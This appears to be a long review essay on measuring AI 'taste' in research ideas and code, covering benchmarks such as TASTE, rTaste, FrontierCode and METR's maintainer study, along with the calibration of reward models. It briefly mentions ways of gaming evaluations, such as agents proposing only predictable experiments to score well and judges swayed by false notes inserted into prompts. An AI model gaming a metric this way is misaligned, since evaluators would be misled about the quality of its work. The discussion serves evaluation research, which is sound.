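Other conferences have focused on controlling reviewers' own use of AI. ICML 2026 had one policy that banned AI in reviewing and another that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because 506 reviewers linked to them had broken the rules they had agreed to.

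NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* describes a more informative design for 2026. Volunteer reviewers work under different conditions, including open-ended and more structured use of a language model, and area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. Hiding the condition removes the labelling problem in the AAAI survey, although the area chairs' opinions are still the measure of quality.

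For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires reviewers to file an initial report written without AI, and treats a substantial mismatch between that report and the final review as misrepresentation. The rule is meant to catch misuse, but if the initial reports included scores, researchers could also use them to measure how much AI assistance changes a reviewer's scores.

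## Can AI models tell which research idea is better?

Someone choosing between research proposals has to judge them without the results that a reviewer of a finished paper can look at. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to find out whether AI models choose between proposals the way experienced researchers do. They focused on AI safety, where it is often impossible to check which of two proposals was better, because much of the work concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet.

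### How ten researchers labelled the proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each one, it inferred a question that could have motivated the proposal, such as why defences that score well in tests still fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues added their own questions and kept 45 in total. The model then drafted 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of filtering left three for each, or 135 in all. The filtering had removed the worst ideas, so the researchers had no obviously bad proposals to agree about.

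Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to a full-time safety researcher's work) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could therefore compare each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had discussed the proposals separately.

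| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, compares all the judgements before discussion with only the most confident ones after it. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped when researchers felt sure afterwards, but this happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, and a rise from 59% to 68% on about 70 comparisons could easily be chance. Weak and medium confidence didn't predict agreement.

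Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. For proposals answering the same question, this raised agreement to 83% but left fewer than 20 pairs. They got more pairs by matching proposals written for different questions, where the same filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they also limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

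That estimate is rough because often nobody in the other discussion pair had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues drew one outside score for each proposal, sometimes from two different people, and checked which was higher. If one person scores more harshly than the other, the order of the two proposals can reverse even when both people agree about the quality of each. In the 50 pairs of proposals where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

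The 77% figure applies only to pairs that someone found easy. On the unfiltered pairs, which are more like the choices a funder faces, these researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance.

### What the researchers disagreed about

A language model sorted the causes of disagreement in the recorded discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 11% came from confusing text or uncertainty about how fully a proposal had to answer its question. More care and more reading could remove most of these disagreements.

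A further 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. An experiment could settle many of those, though not in time to help with the choice. Only 21% came from the researchers giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, which are the the closest to the differences Hume thought blameless. The remaining 19% had other causes.

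### Nineteen models and 92 pairs

Each model gave a probability that one proposal would beat the other. Baig and colleagues averaged these probabilities over both orders of presentation, and over prompts with and without the motivating question, then converted the averages into choices. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. The lowest score was about 41%, and models that led on other tests, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near 50%.

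A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's lead is weak evidence on its own. Its improvement from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer is somewhat more convincing. Longer reasoning also raised its score from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But both formats used the same 92 pairs, so luck in one could carry over to the other.

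Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right, and random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The scoring instructions told people and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still did so in 42% of their explanations for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. This looks more like a failure to follow instructions than a lack of taste, and it should be easier to fix.

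Some models were also unreliable. Swapping the order of two proposals moved their probabilities by up to 25 points. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The explanations show that models picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. Such a rule could predict the labels in this test but be useless for predicting anyone else's.

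I would read the result as a gap in quick judgements, because neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens of reasoning, and neither side could search the literature to check whether someone had already tried an idea. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers revised their scores after talking to a colleague, while each model worked alone.

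### How high could a perfect judge score?

The labels come from people who disagree on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so 100% isn't a realistic target. Suppose every pair has a truly better proposal, and two researchers each pick it with probability *q*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Setting this to 0.77 and solving for *q* gives

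*q* = (1 + √(2 × 0.77 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.87

A judge who always picked the better proposal would therefore match one researcher's labels only about 87% of the time, which is the agreement ceiling. A model that picks the better proposal with probability *m* would match the labels with probability *mq* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*), so Fable 5's 60% score implies that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, Fable 5 trails a researcher by 23 points (64% against 87%), not the 17 points between the published scores.

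The ceiling also limits how confident a calibrated judge should be. Even someone who knew for certain which proposal was better should give only an 87% chance that the label is correct.

TASTE departs from these assumptions in several ways, which push the ceiling in different directions:

- *Some pairs are harder than others.* Suppose 54% of the pairs have a winner that everyone can see and the other 46% are toss-ups. Researchers would again agree 77% of the time, but now nobody could expect to score above 77%.
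- *The two sides of the comparison aren't equally accurate.* The labels come from researchers who felt sure and saw a large difference, while the scores used to check them had no such filter. If the checkers are right 80% of the time, 77% agreement implies that the labels are right 95% of the time, and the ceiling rises to 95%.
- *Errors may not be independent.* All ten researchers came from one fellowship and one research centre, and may share the same fashions. Shared mistakes raise agreement without making anyone more accurate, and a model with the same prejudices could outscore a perfect judge.
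- *The 77% is itself uncertain.* It rests on 85 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 86%, which would put *q* between 80% and 92%.

So 87% is a reasonable central guess, but a model that reached 80% might have plenty of room left or almost none.

### Letting experiments decide

Fable 5's score was modest, but AI models did much better in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026). In that study, a model plans a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out. *TasteVal* measures how much compute the model needs to match an expert. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

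Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the TASTE results, but the tasks also differ in how much feedback they give, a factor Kahneman and Klein emphasise. On TasteVal, a model gets the result of each experiment and can change course, so a bad guess wastes one experiment. On TASTE, it gets a single guess and no feedback. A high TasteVal score would show that a model can search efficiently for improvements once someone has set the problem and the scoring method, but not that it can pick a problem worth solving. The score also depends on results, not on stated probabilities.

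*rTaste* does test probabilities. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. For each experiment, the model set a numerical threshold, gave the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments and completed 412. Including the low-ranked experiments avoids a problem that managers face in hiring, where they never learn how rejected applicants would have done.

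The models' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192. Predicting the pass rate seen on the other papers for every experiment would have scored worse, at 0.240, so the forecasts contained information. The table compares each model's score with the uncertainty term from Murphy's formula, which is the score a forecaster would get by always predicting that model's actual pass rate.

| Model | Experiments that passed | Uncertainty | Model's Brier score |
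|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 |

Astra's score is almost twice as good as Fable 5.1's, in large part because Astra's experiments seldom passed, which made them easier to forecast. Relative to the uncertainty, Astra improved by 25%, Fable 5.1 by 10%, and Opus 5.5, Sol and Muse Spark by about 20%. Luna did worse than a flat forecast. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident on average and the other four were overconfident, so no single correction would work for all six.

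Designing an experiment gave the models no measurable advantage in predicting its outcome. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five plans, forecast about as well. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a better score, 0.179, much as averaging helped the wine judges.

A good forecast here doesn't imply a good experiment, because each model chose its own threshold for passing. In one case, four plans tested the same claim and all four results supported it, but the three plans with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed and the one with a threshold of 8 failed. Reviewers still learned something about the hypothesis from half of the sound experiments that failed. An agent could get an excellent Brier score by proposing only experiments with predictable results, which would be a poor use of a research budget.

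The rankings come closer to measuring taste, but the evidence from them is weaker. Three AI auditors ranked the finished experiments by research value. The model's first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well (a difference of 3 points, with an interval from −8 to 15). Models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them highest.

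The auditors' verdicts are also open to doubt, because the auditors had seen the results and favoured experiments that passed, and two of the three were among the models being tested. They did, however, catch 8 of 10 defects planted in one set of experiments without wrongly flagging any of the originals. *rTaste* has no human baseline, so it can't show whether researchers would choose better. A model that scored well on its forecasts would have calibrated knowledge of what experiments will show, and one that scored well on its rankings would agree with the auditors about which experiments were worth running.

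### Letting the research community decide

Other tests measure ideas against what researchers later do, much as Hume relied on the test of time. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write over 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

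The comparison covers the earlier work each document cites and the document's idea, which a language model breaks down into contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rarer matches count for more. Human papers don't match each other closely either, so Zhong and colleagues use the score human papers get when compared with one another as the human level, instead of 100%. In machine-learning systems, for example, the 2026 papers scored only 13.6% on ideas. On average, the AI proposals reached 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. They often addressed the same problems as the human papers but seldom took the same approaches.

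Part of the gap may be unfair to the models, because someone publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, while the agents' reading stopped in December. The measure's ranking of models also doesn't follow general ability. In machine-learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, reached 5.95% on ideas with its best method, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, reached 2.32%. This may be because vaguer proposals match more papers.

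A high score would show that a model's proposals resemble what a field goes on to do. The field could still have chosen badly, or largely by accident, like the listeners in the eight music worlds. To test whether proposals with no human counterpart were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts rated the ones with no human counterpart lowest, which suggests that most were weaker ideas. But experts may share their field's fashions, so this can't rule out a few neglected good ones. IdeaTaste doesn't measure calibration, because the agents give no probabilities, and it doesn't have them choose between given ideas.

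*TastyBench* (2025) does test how well a model chooses between research projects. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, using citations gained per month over 15 months. A model read summaries with the results removed and chose the more promising project from each pair. *TastyBench* then converted these choices into Elo ratings and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched the citation ranking.

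Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did badly, even when the prompt specified that fast citations were the only goal. Gemini's correlation reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often contain hints about the results. These models are now about a year old, and some developers have since trained models directly on citations, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible today.

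A high score on TastyBench would show that a model can pick out which published papers will become popular. It would not show that the model can spot projects that will fail, since all 38 papers had at least 20 citations. TastyBench calls citation speed a flawed proxy and notes that nobody has tested whether people can predict it. It also used only the order of the Elo ratings, although the ratings imply a probability for every pair and could have supported a calibration test.

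*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest of these measures, an index that gives each of 300 papers from six disciplines a score out of 100 based on publication records.

| Part of the index | Weight |
|---|---|
| Citations | 29.5% |
| Journal prestige | 15.3% |
| New combinations of concepts | 12.9% |
| Breadth of references | 11.8% |
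| Difference from earlier work | 11.6% |
| Size and international spread of the team | 10.1% |
| Disruption of existing literature | 8.9% |

Gao and colleagues set the index's weights by finding which parts best predicted citations and journal prestige in 998 quantum-physics papers, then applied those weights to every discipline. The index therefore gives higher scores to papers with traits that already go with citations and prestige. Two papers with identical text could differ by up to ten points because one had a larger team from more countries, even though a reader would find no difference in quality.

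Models did best when they could look up citation counts, journals and author lists, which raised the scores of Claude Fable 5 and three Qwen models from roughly 20–33 to 47–52 out of 100. On the three parts that sound most like taste (new concepts, difference from earlier work and disruption), the models' scores had almost no correlation with the index, with or without these tools. A high overall score would therefore show that a model can estimate a published paper's standing, which is useful, but not that it could have recognised the idea's promise beforehand.

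The scoring penalises a model that rates every paper too generously, which a test of pairwise choices can't detect. But an accurate score out of 100 isn't a calibrated probability. When the models use the tools, they also output a confidence figure for each assessment, but Gao and colleagues don't score those figures.

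## Can the quality of code be judged reliably beyond its tests?

Programmers can assess part of the quality of code in seconds by running tests. A test gives the program an input and checks whether the output is right. Passing shows that the code works in the cases somebody thought to test, but not that it works in other cases or is free of faults that don't affect the output.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes one such fault. A project wanted all its warnings to go through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. Users see the same text as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the output can't detect the fault. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, Opus's version would save only the first line and still print the rest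 on the screen.

That makes the code harder to change later. Reviewers also ask whether other people can read the code, whether it changes only what it needs to, and whether it follows the conventions of the surrounding code. A project's maintainers weigh all this when they decide whether to accept, or "merge", a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code.

### Would maintainers merge code that passes its tests?

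METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this in a study published in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes the tests. Four maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI models, without being told who or what had written them. For its main results, METR used the maintainers' reviews only for pull requests that had passed the tests, and counted those that had failed as rejected.

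The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. Like the judges in Hodgson's repeated tastings, the projects did not reliably repeat their verdicts, although a different maintainer may have made the original decision and standards may have changed since. The figure is higher than the 49% of accepted NeurIPS papers that a second committee also accepted in 2021, but conferences, unlike maintainers, have to reject most submissions.

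METR treats 68% as the score that perfectly good code would get from the maintainers, and divides each model's maintainer score by it. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 35 percentage points higher than their maintainer scores before this correction and 24 points higher after it. Even with the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

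Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good code but never accept bad code. Suppose a share *m* of a model's solutions deserves merging, and maintainers wrongly accept a share *f* of the rest. Then

share merged = 0.68*m* + *f*(1 − *m*)

If *f* is 0 and the maintainers merge 34%, *m* is 50%, as METR calculates. If *f* is 10%, *m* is 41%, so METR's correction would overstate the models' score. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 pull requests. The true figure could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted score in this example between 43% and 63%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

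Taste explains only part of the gap between passing the tests and being merged. Some solutions passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke something else, and better tests could have caught those. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's standards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of solutions that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many more passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality.

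METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a pull request as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written pull requests met this standard. The models' scores were again about half of what the tests implied.

The study has several limits, which METR mostly points out itself:

- Its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so the results say little about how current models would do.
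- It covers 95 problems from three projects, and the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.
- The maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.
- They may have recognised some of the human-written code, or guessed from its style that other code came from a model.
- The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a pull request after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code.

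Each maintainer also rated their confidence in every decision from 1 to 10. METR's published analysis doesn't use those ratings, so we don't know whether maintainers were more consistent when they felt sure.

### Turning a maintainer's taste into a rubric

Asking maintainers to review every new model's work would be slow and expensive. FrontierCode, a benchmark that the company Cognition launched in June 2026, instead has them write down their standards in advance. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a rubric for each one, which is a list of weighted criteria.

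Some criteria are "blockers", which a solution must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A solution that fails one scores 0, however good the rest of it is. Any other solution's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Using the new function for every line of a warning was a blocker, so Opus 4.8's version would have scored 0. Another maintainer might have merged it and asked for a tidier version later.

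Some of what sounds like taste is easy to check automatically. FrontierCode tests whether an AI agent has written useful tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. It checks restraint by limiting which files a solution may alter and how many lines it may add. For matters such as readability, a language model compares the solution with the maintainer's written instructions.

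Lu and colleagues describe how they check these more subjective criteria. The maintainer first plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a bad solution. Next, the maintainer writes a good solution that differs from the official one, to see whether the rubric wrongly fails it, and then writes four solutions of varying quality, which should get scores spread between 0 and 100%. Other engineers and a Cognition researcher review the result.

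Cognition calls the four-solution step "calibration", but it involves no probabilities. It tests whether better solutions can be told apart from worse ones, and only by the standards of the person who wrote the rubric. Lu and colleagues don't report how often a second maintainer of the same project would agree with those standards, and METR's 68% suggests many would disagree on particular cases.

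At launch, Opus 4.8 came first with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. GPT-5.5 was second on the hardest 50 with 6.3%. Scores rose quickly, and in October Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with more blockers. The table compares five models on version 2.0 and on version 1.1, a revision of the original.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
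|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much better. The gap between the first and last of these five grew from about 10 points to 28. This may be partly because the new version emphasizes thoroughness more. For example, if a user reports a bug and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, a good solution fixes both, even though the user reported only one.

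Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it benefits if customers believe that a good model alone isn't enough. It also keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't check the rubrics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the models work through different agent programs, including Devin, so a score partly reflects the program. But models also have a lot of room for improvement on another company's benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, which requires taste as well as correctness. Snorkel AI lists four models tied at 34.7% on it.

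FrontierCode also gives a reason not to treat merged code as the gold standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the official solution differs from the code the project merged, often because closer review found subtle errors. In one case, an AI agent checking the tasks found a security flaw in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

### Choosing what to improve

LogicStar's *CodeTaste* tests whether agents can decide for themselves what needs improving, whereas FrontierCode specifies what to build. It uses 100 large refactorings, in which programmers reorganised existing code without changing what it does. The median refactoring altered 73 files. An average of 93 automatic rules per task check whether the agent has made the same changes as the programmers, and an agent that breaks the code gets no credit.

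When the instructions described the refactoring in detail, the best agent scored 69.6%. When they named only the area to work on, the best score was 7.9%. *CodeTaste* (2026) describes a third version, in which the agent wrote five different plans, a judge that knew what the programmers had done picked the closest one, and the agent carried it out. GPT-5.2 then scored 20.6%. Some of its plans were therefore closer to the programmers' choices than what agents did when they started work immediately, but the judge had to pick those plans out.

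The low score of 7.9% measures agreement with a single group of programmers, so an agent that picked a different, equally good refactoring would score badly. The same code could often be improved in several ways, and LogicStar doesn't report how often a second group would choose the same one. The models are also old by now, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. Still, the large drop between the detailed and the vague instructions shows that those agents could carry out most of a refactoring that they would not have chosen.

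### How well do AI judges agree with developers?

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges on choices developers had made while working. Each developer had seen two AI responses and picked one. The responses were suggested completions of a line or block of code, edits the developer had requested, or answers in a chat. The judges saw each pair once in each order.

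The table shows the judge that did best in each setting when its verdict stayed the same in both orders. The third column gives the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Setting | Best judge's agreement with the developer | Pairs with a consistent verdict | Human annotators' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 82% | 83% |
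| Requested edits | 56% (Skywork Critic) | 57% | 67% |
| Chat | 67% (Atla Selene 1) | 36% | 70% |

Selene's 67% in chat is much less impressive than it looks, because on nearly two thirds of the pairs its verdict changed with the order of the answers or it gave no valid verdict. The human figures are also uncertain. They compare the annotators' majority opinion with the developer's choice on only 30 pairs per setting, so the 70% for chat could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%. People also found these choices hard to predict, perhaps because the developer knew things about the project that others couldn't see.

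Mittal and colleagues also found that when judging completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked as intended and too little to whether it was clear. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones that addressed their particular problem. These are average tendencies, and the newest general-purpose model in the study was GPT-5, so current judges may differ.

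Claims about the code can also sway judges. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave AI judges pairs of solutions, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and added short notes to the prompt without changing the code. One note, which was sometimes false, said that the first solution was a refined version and the second an unrefined draft. On hard program repairs, this note raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 43% to 62% when the right solution came first, and lowered it from 55% to 37% when the wrong solution came first.

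A larger model was also vulnerable. In a task about choosing correct tests, a GPT model's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% when it was given a note that the right answer included "rich formatting and engaging trivia". The judge could in principle have worked out the correct answer for these pairs. Judgements of readability have no such answer, so notes might influence them even more, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test that.

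### What an average rating hides

Studies of AI judges often combine several people's ratings into one, such as the median, and treat it as the correct rating. The median is 3 when three people all rate a piece of code 3 out of 5, but also when they rate it 1, 3 and 5. A judge that answers 3 is counted as correct both times, though in the second case it agrees with only one of the three people.

In November 2026, He, Shan and colleagues reanalysed three sets of ratings in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. In one set, nine computer science students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. Agreement among the students was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between an AI judge, Mistral Large, and the students' median rating was 0.28, so the AI seemed to do better than a person.

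The comparison is unfair because a median is less noisy than one person's rating, just as a panel's average was for wine. To correct for this, He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight. The students' agreement rose to 0.40, above the AI judge's 0.28, although the difference was not statistically significant. In this fairer comparison, the AI judges that had done best in the original studies scored below people on all three sets.

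When an AI judge seems to beat people on the items they dispute most, its lead can come from how those items were chosen. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median rating at 0.41 to 0.45 on code summaries where all three raters disagreed, while the raters' agreement was around 0. But the researchers had selected these summaries because the raters disagreed, which guarantees that the raters will score poorly. To see how much this mattered, they put one of the raters in the AI's place and used only the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. That rater seemed to beat the other two by a similar margin, so the AI's lead is no evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

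Newer models did not consistently improve on the older judges. On readability, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19, well below the students' 0.40. Two systems that combined several verdicts from a smaller model scored 0.46 and 0.52, about as well as the students or better. This is encouraging for panels of AI judges, but the same systems did badly on some other ratings. Matching the students' median also may not be worth much, because the students agreed so little with each other.

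The AI judges in these three studies were not asked for probabilities. The results show how often the judges agree with people and what sways their verdicts, but not whether a judge can predict its own errors.

### Could later events show who was right?

When people disagree about whether code is easy to change, they partly disagree about what will happen to it later. A project's history records what did happen, so an AI reviewer could estimate the probabilities of several later outcomes, and those estimates could be checked against the history.

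| What the reviewer judges | Later outcome | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bugs | Someone has to fix the code | How many people use it and report problems |
| Whether to merge the change at all | The project reverses it | Changes of plan |
| Ease of later change | How long the next change takes, and whether it causes bugs | The size of the change and the programmer's skill |
| Readability | How quickly and correctly a newcomer can explain the code | The newcomer's experience |

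Defects are probably the easiest evidence of code quality to use. When programmers fix a bug, the project's records show which earlier change last touched the lines they altered, so researchers can often trace the bug to its source. This works less well for bugs caused by missing code, since there is no faulty line to trace. Judging code by its defects also makes unused code look better than it is, because nobody runs into its bugs.

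Mittal and colleagues cite two papers that take different approaches to measuring how easy code is to change. In 2024, Bishop and Simske proposed measuring how long code lasts before anyone modifies it, reasoning that better code lasts longer. This is easy to calculate, but good code at the centre of a project may change often because people keep building on it, and bad code may survive for years because people are afraid to change it. Hanenberg and colleagues instead ran an experiment in which programmers did maintenance tasks with and without static types, which are labels that say what kind of data each part of a program handles. Static types helped the programmers understand undocumented code and fix some kinds of errors, but not errors in the program's logic. An experiment like this measures ease of change much more directly, but it takes far more work for each piece of code.

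A reviewer should also give later problems a lower probability than her verdict on the code might suggest. In the warning function example, suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will change where warnings go in the next two years, and a 90% chance that Opus's version will misbehave if they do. A reviewer who fully understands the flaw should put the chance of trouble at only 18%, even if she is almost certain that the other version is better.

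Rare outcomes make skill hard to see in a Brier score. If a project reverses 2% of its merged changes, forecasting 2% every time scores 0.0196. Suppose a reviewer instead correctly gives a tenth of the changes a 10% chance of reversal and the rest a 1.1% chance. Knowing which changes are about nine times as risky as the others would be very useful, yet the reviewer's Brier score is 0.0189, hardly better than the flat forecast.

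Maintainers don't see how the changes they reject would have turned out, but anyone can copy a project and try both versions. Researchers could take two solutions to the same problem, have programmers or AI agents make the same later change to each, and record which one took longer to change or broke. A reviewer could predict the result beforehand and check the prediction within hours.

Snorkel AI's LibraryDesignBench already applies part of this idea by measuring how well agents design libraries (collections of reusable code) that other agents can use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9%. Agents may struggle with different things than people do, so an agent-only experiment would need checking against some human programmers before its results could be used to measure how easily people can maintain code.

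## How could a model be trained to have calibrated taste?

A chess program's value network learns calibrated forecasts because every training game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Research and code seldom produce such a clear result, so developers train models on experts' preferences, written rubrics, community signals such as citations, or later outcomes such as benchmark scores. The model learns to predict a different event from each of these labels. The reward determines whether training encourages the model to report its actual confidence.

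### Learning from experts' votes

The usual way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score *r* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The Elo formula is the same equation on a different scale, with a gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points. A language model trained to output these scores is called a reward model, because developers use its scores as rewards when training another model.

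Suppose 100 experts compare two papers and 77 prefer A, which is about how often the researchers in TASTE agreed after their discussions. If *p* is the probability that the model gives A, training minimises

−0.77 ln *p* − 0.23 ln(1 − *p*)

As the gap between the scores widens, this quantity changes at a rate of *p* − 0.77. Widening the gap therefore helps while *p* is below 77% and hurts once *p* is above it. Training settles at *p* = 77%, where the gap is ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2.

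Now suppose someone tidies the data by replacing the 100 votes with the majority's verdict, "A is better". Training then minimises −ln *p*. As the gap widens, this loss changes at a rate of *p* − 1, which is negative for every *p* below 100%, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. A gap of 5 already gives 99.3%, and training on this pair would still push it higher. In practice, the gap is limited because training eventually stops and the model has to fit other pairs too.

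The majority label is correct for the panel, but a large panel's majority is easier to predict than one expert's vote. A model that gives A 99% may be calibrated for the panel's majority but badly overconfident about the next expert's vote. Against individual votes, its Brier score would be 0.225, compared with 0.177 for predicting the actual rate of 77% and 0.25 for predicting 50%.

Developers can avoid this without collecting 100 votes per pair. One vote on each of many similar pairs would teach the model to predict 77%, just as a chess network learns from positions that each have a single result. The harm comes from discarding minority votes or dropping disputed pairs, because the model then never sees a near tie. TASTE's filter kept only pairs that some researcher found easy, which is reasonable for a test but would make a poor training set.

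In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements over which of two chatbot answers is better. In one dataset, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers, and they disagreed on 39% of the pairs. Most disagreements in that dataset and a second one came from matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, and far fewer came from annotators' errors. Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry models on the votes. On pairs that most people had called a tie, a model trained on majority labels gave the answer it favored an average 66% chance of being preferred, and a model trained on every vote gave 58%.

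Training on every vote helped only partly, since the models were still about as confident on pairs that divided people as on pairs that people agreed about. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) also found only slight improvements in calibration when each item had few annotations.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a single score, can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. A predicted 50% chance that one paper is preferred to another could mean that everyone finds them equally good, or that half the experts love one of them and half hate it. One remedy is to give each item an average score and a spread. Pairwise comparisons alone can't determine these, because doubling every average and spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this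 by also labelling whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. For papers, the two bars could be "worth accepting" and "worth a talk". Their method beat standard reward models on four datasets where people's preferences diverged.

### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics like FrontierCode's can also supply rewards for training. An AI judge checks the criteria, and the weighted score is the reward. *PaperGym* (2026) uses rubrics to train models to write research plans. These plans can't be checked automatically, and training requires more of them than experts can review. *PaperGym* takes a research problem from a published paper and draws the criteria from the paper's solution.

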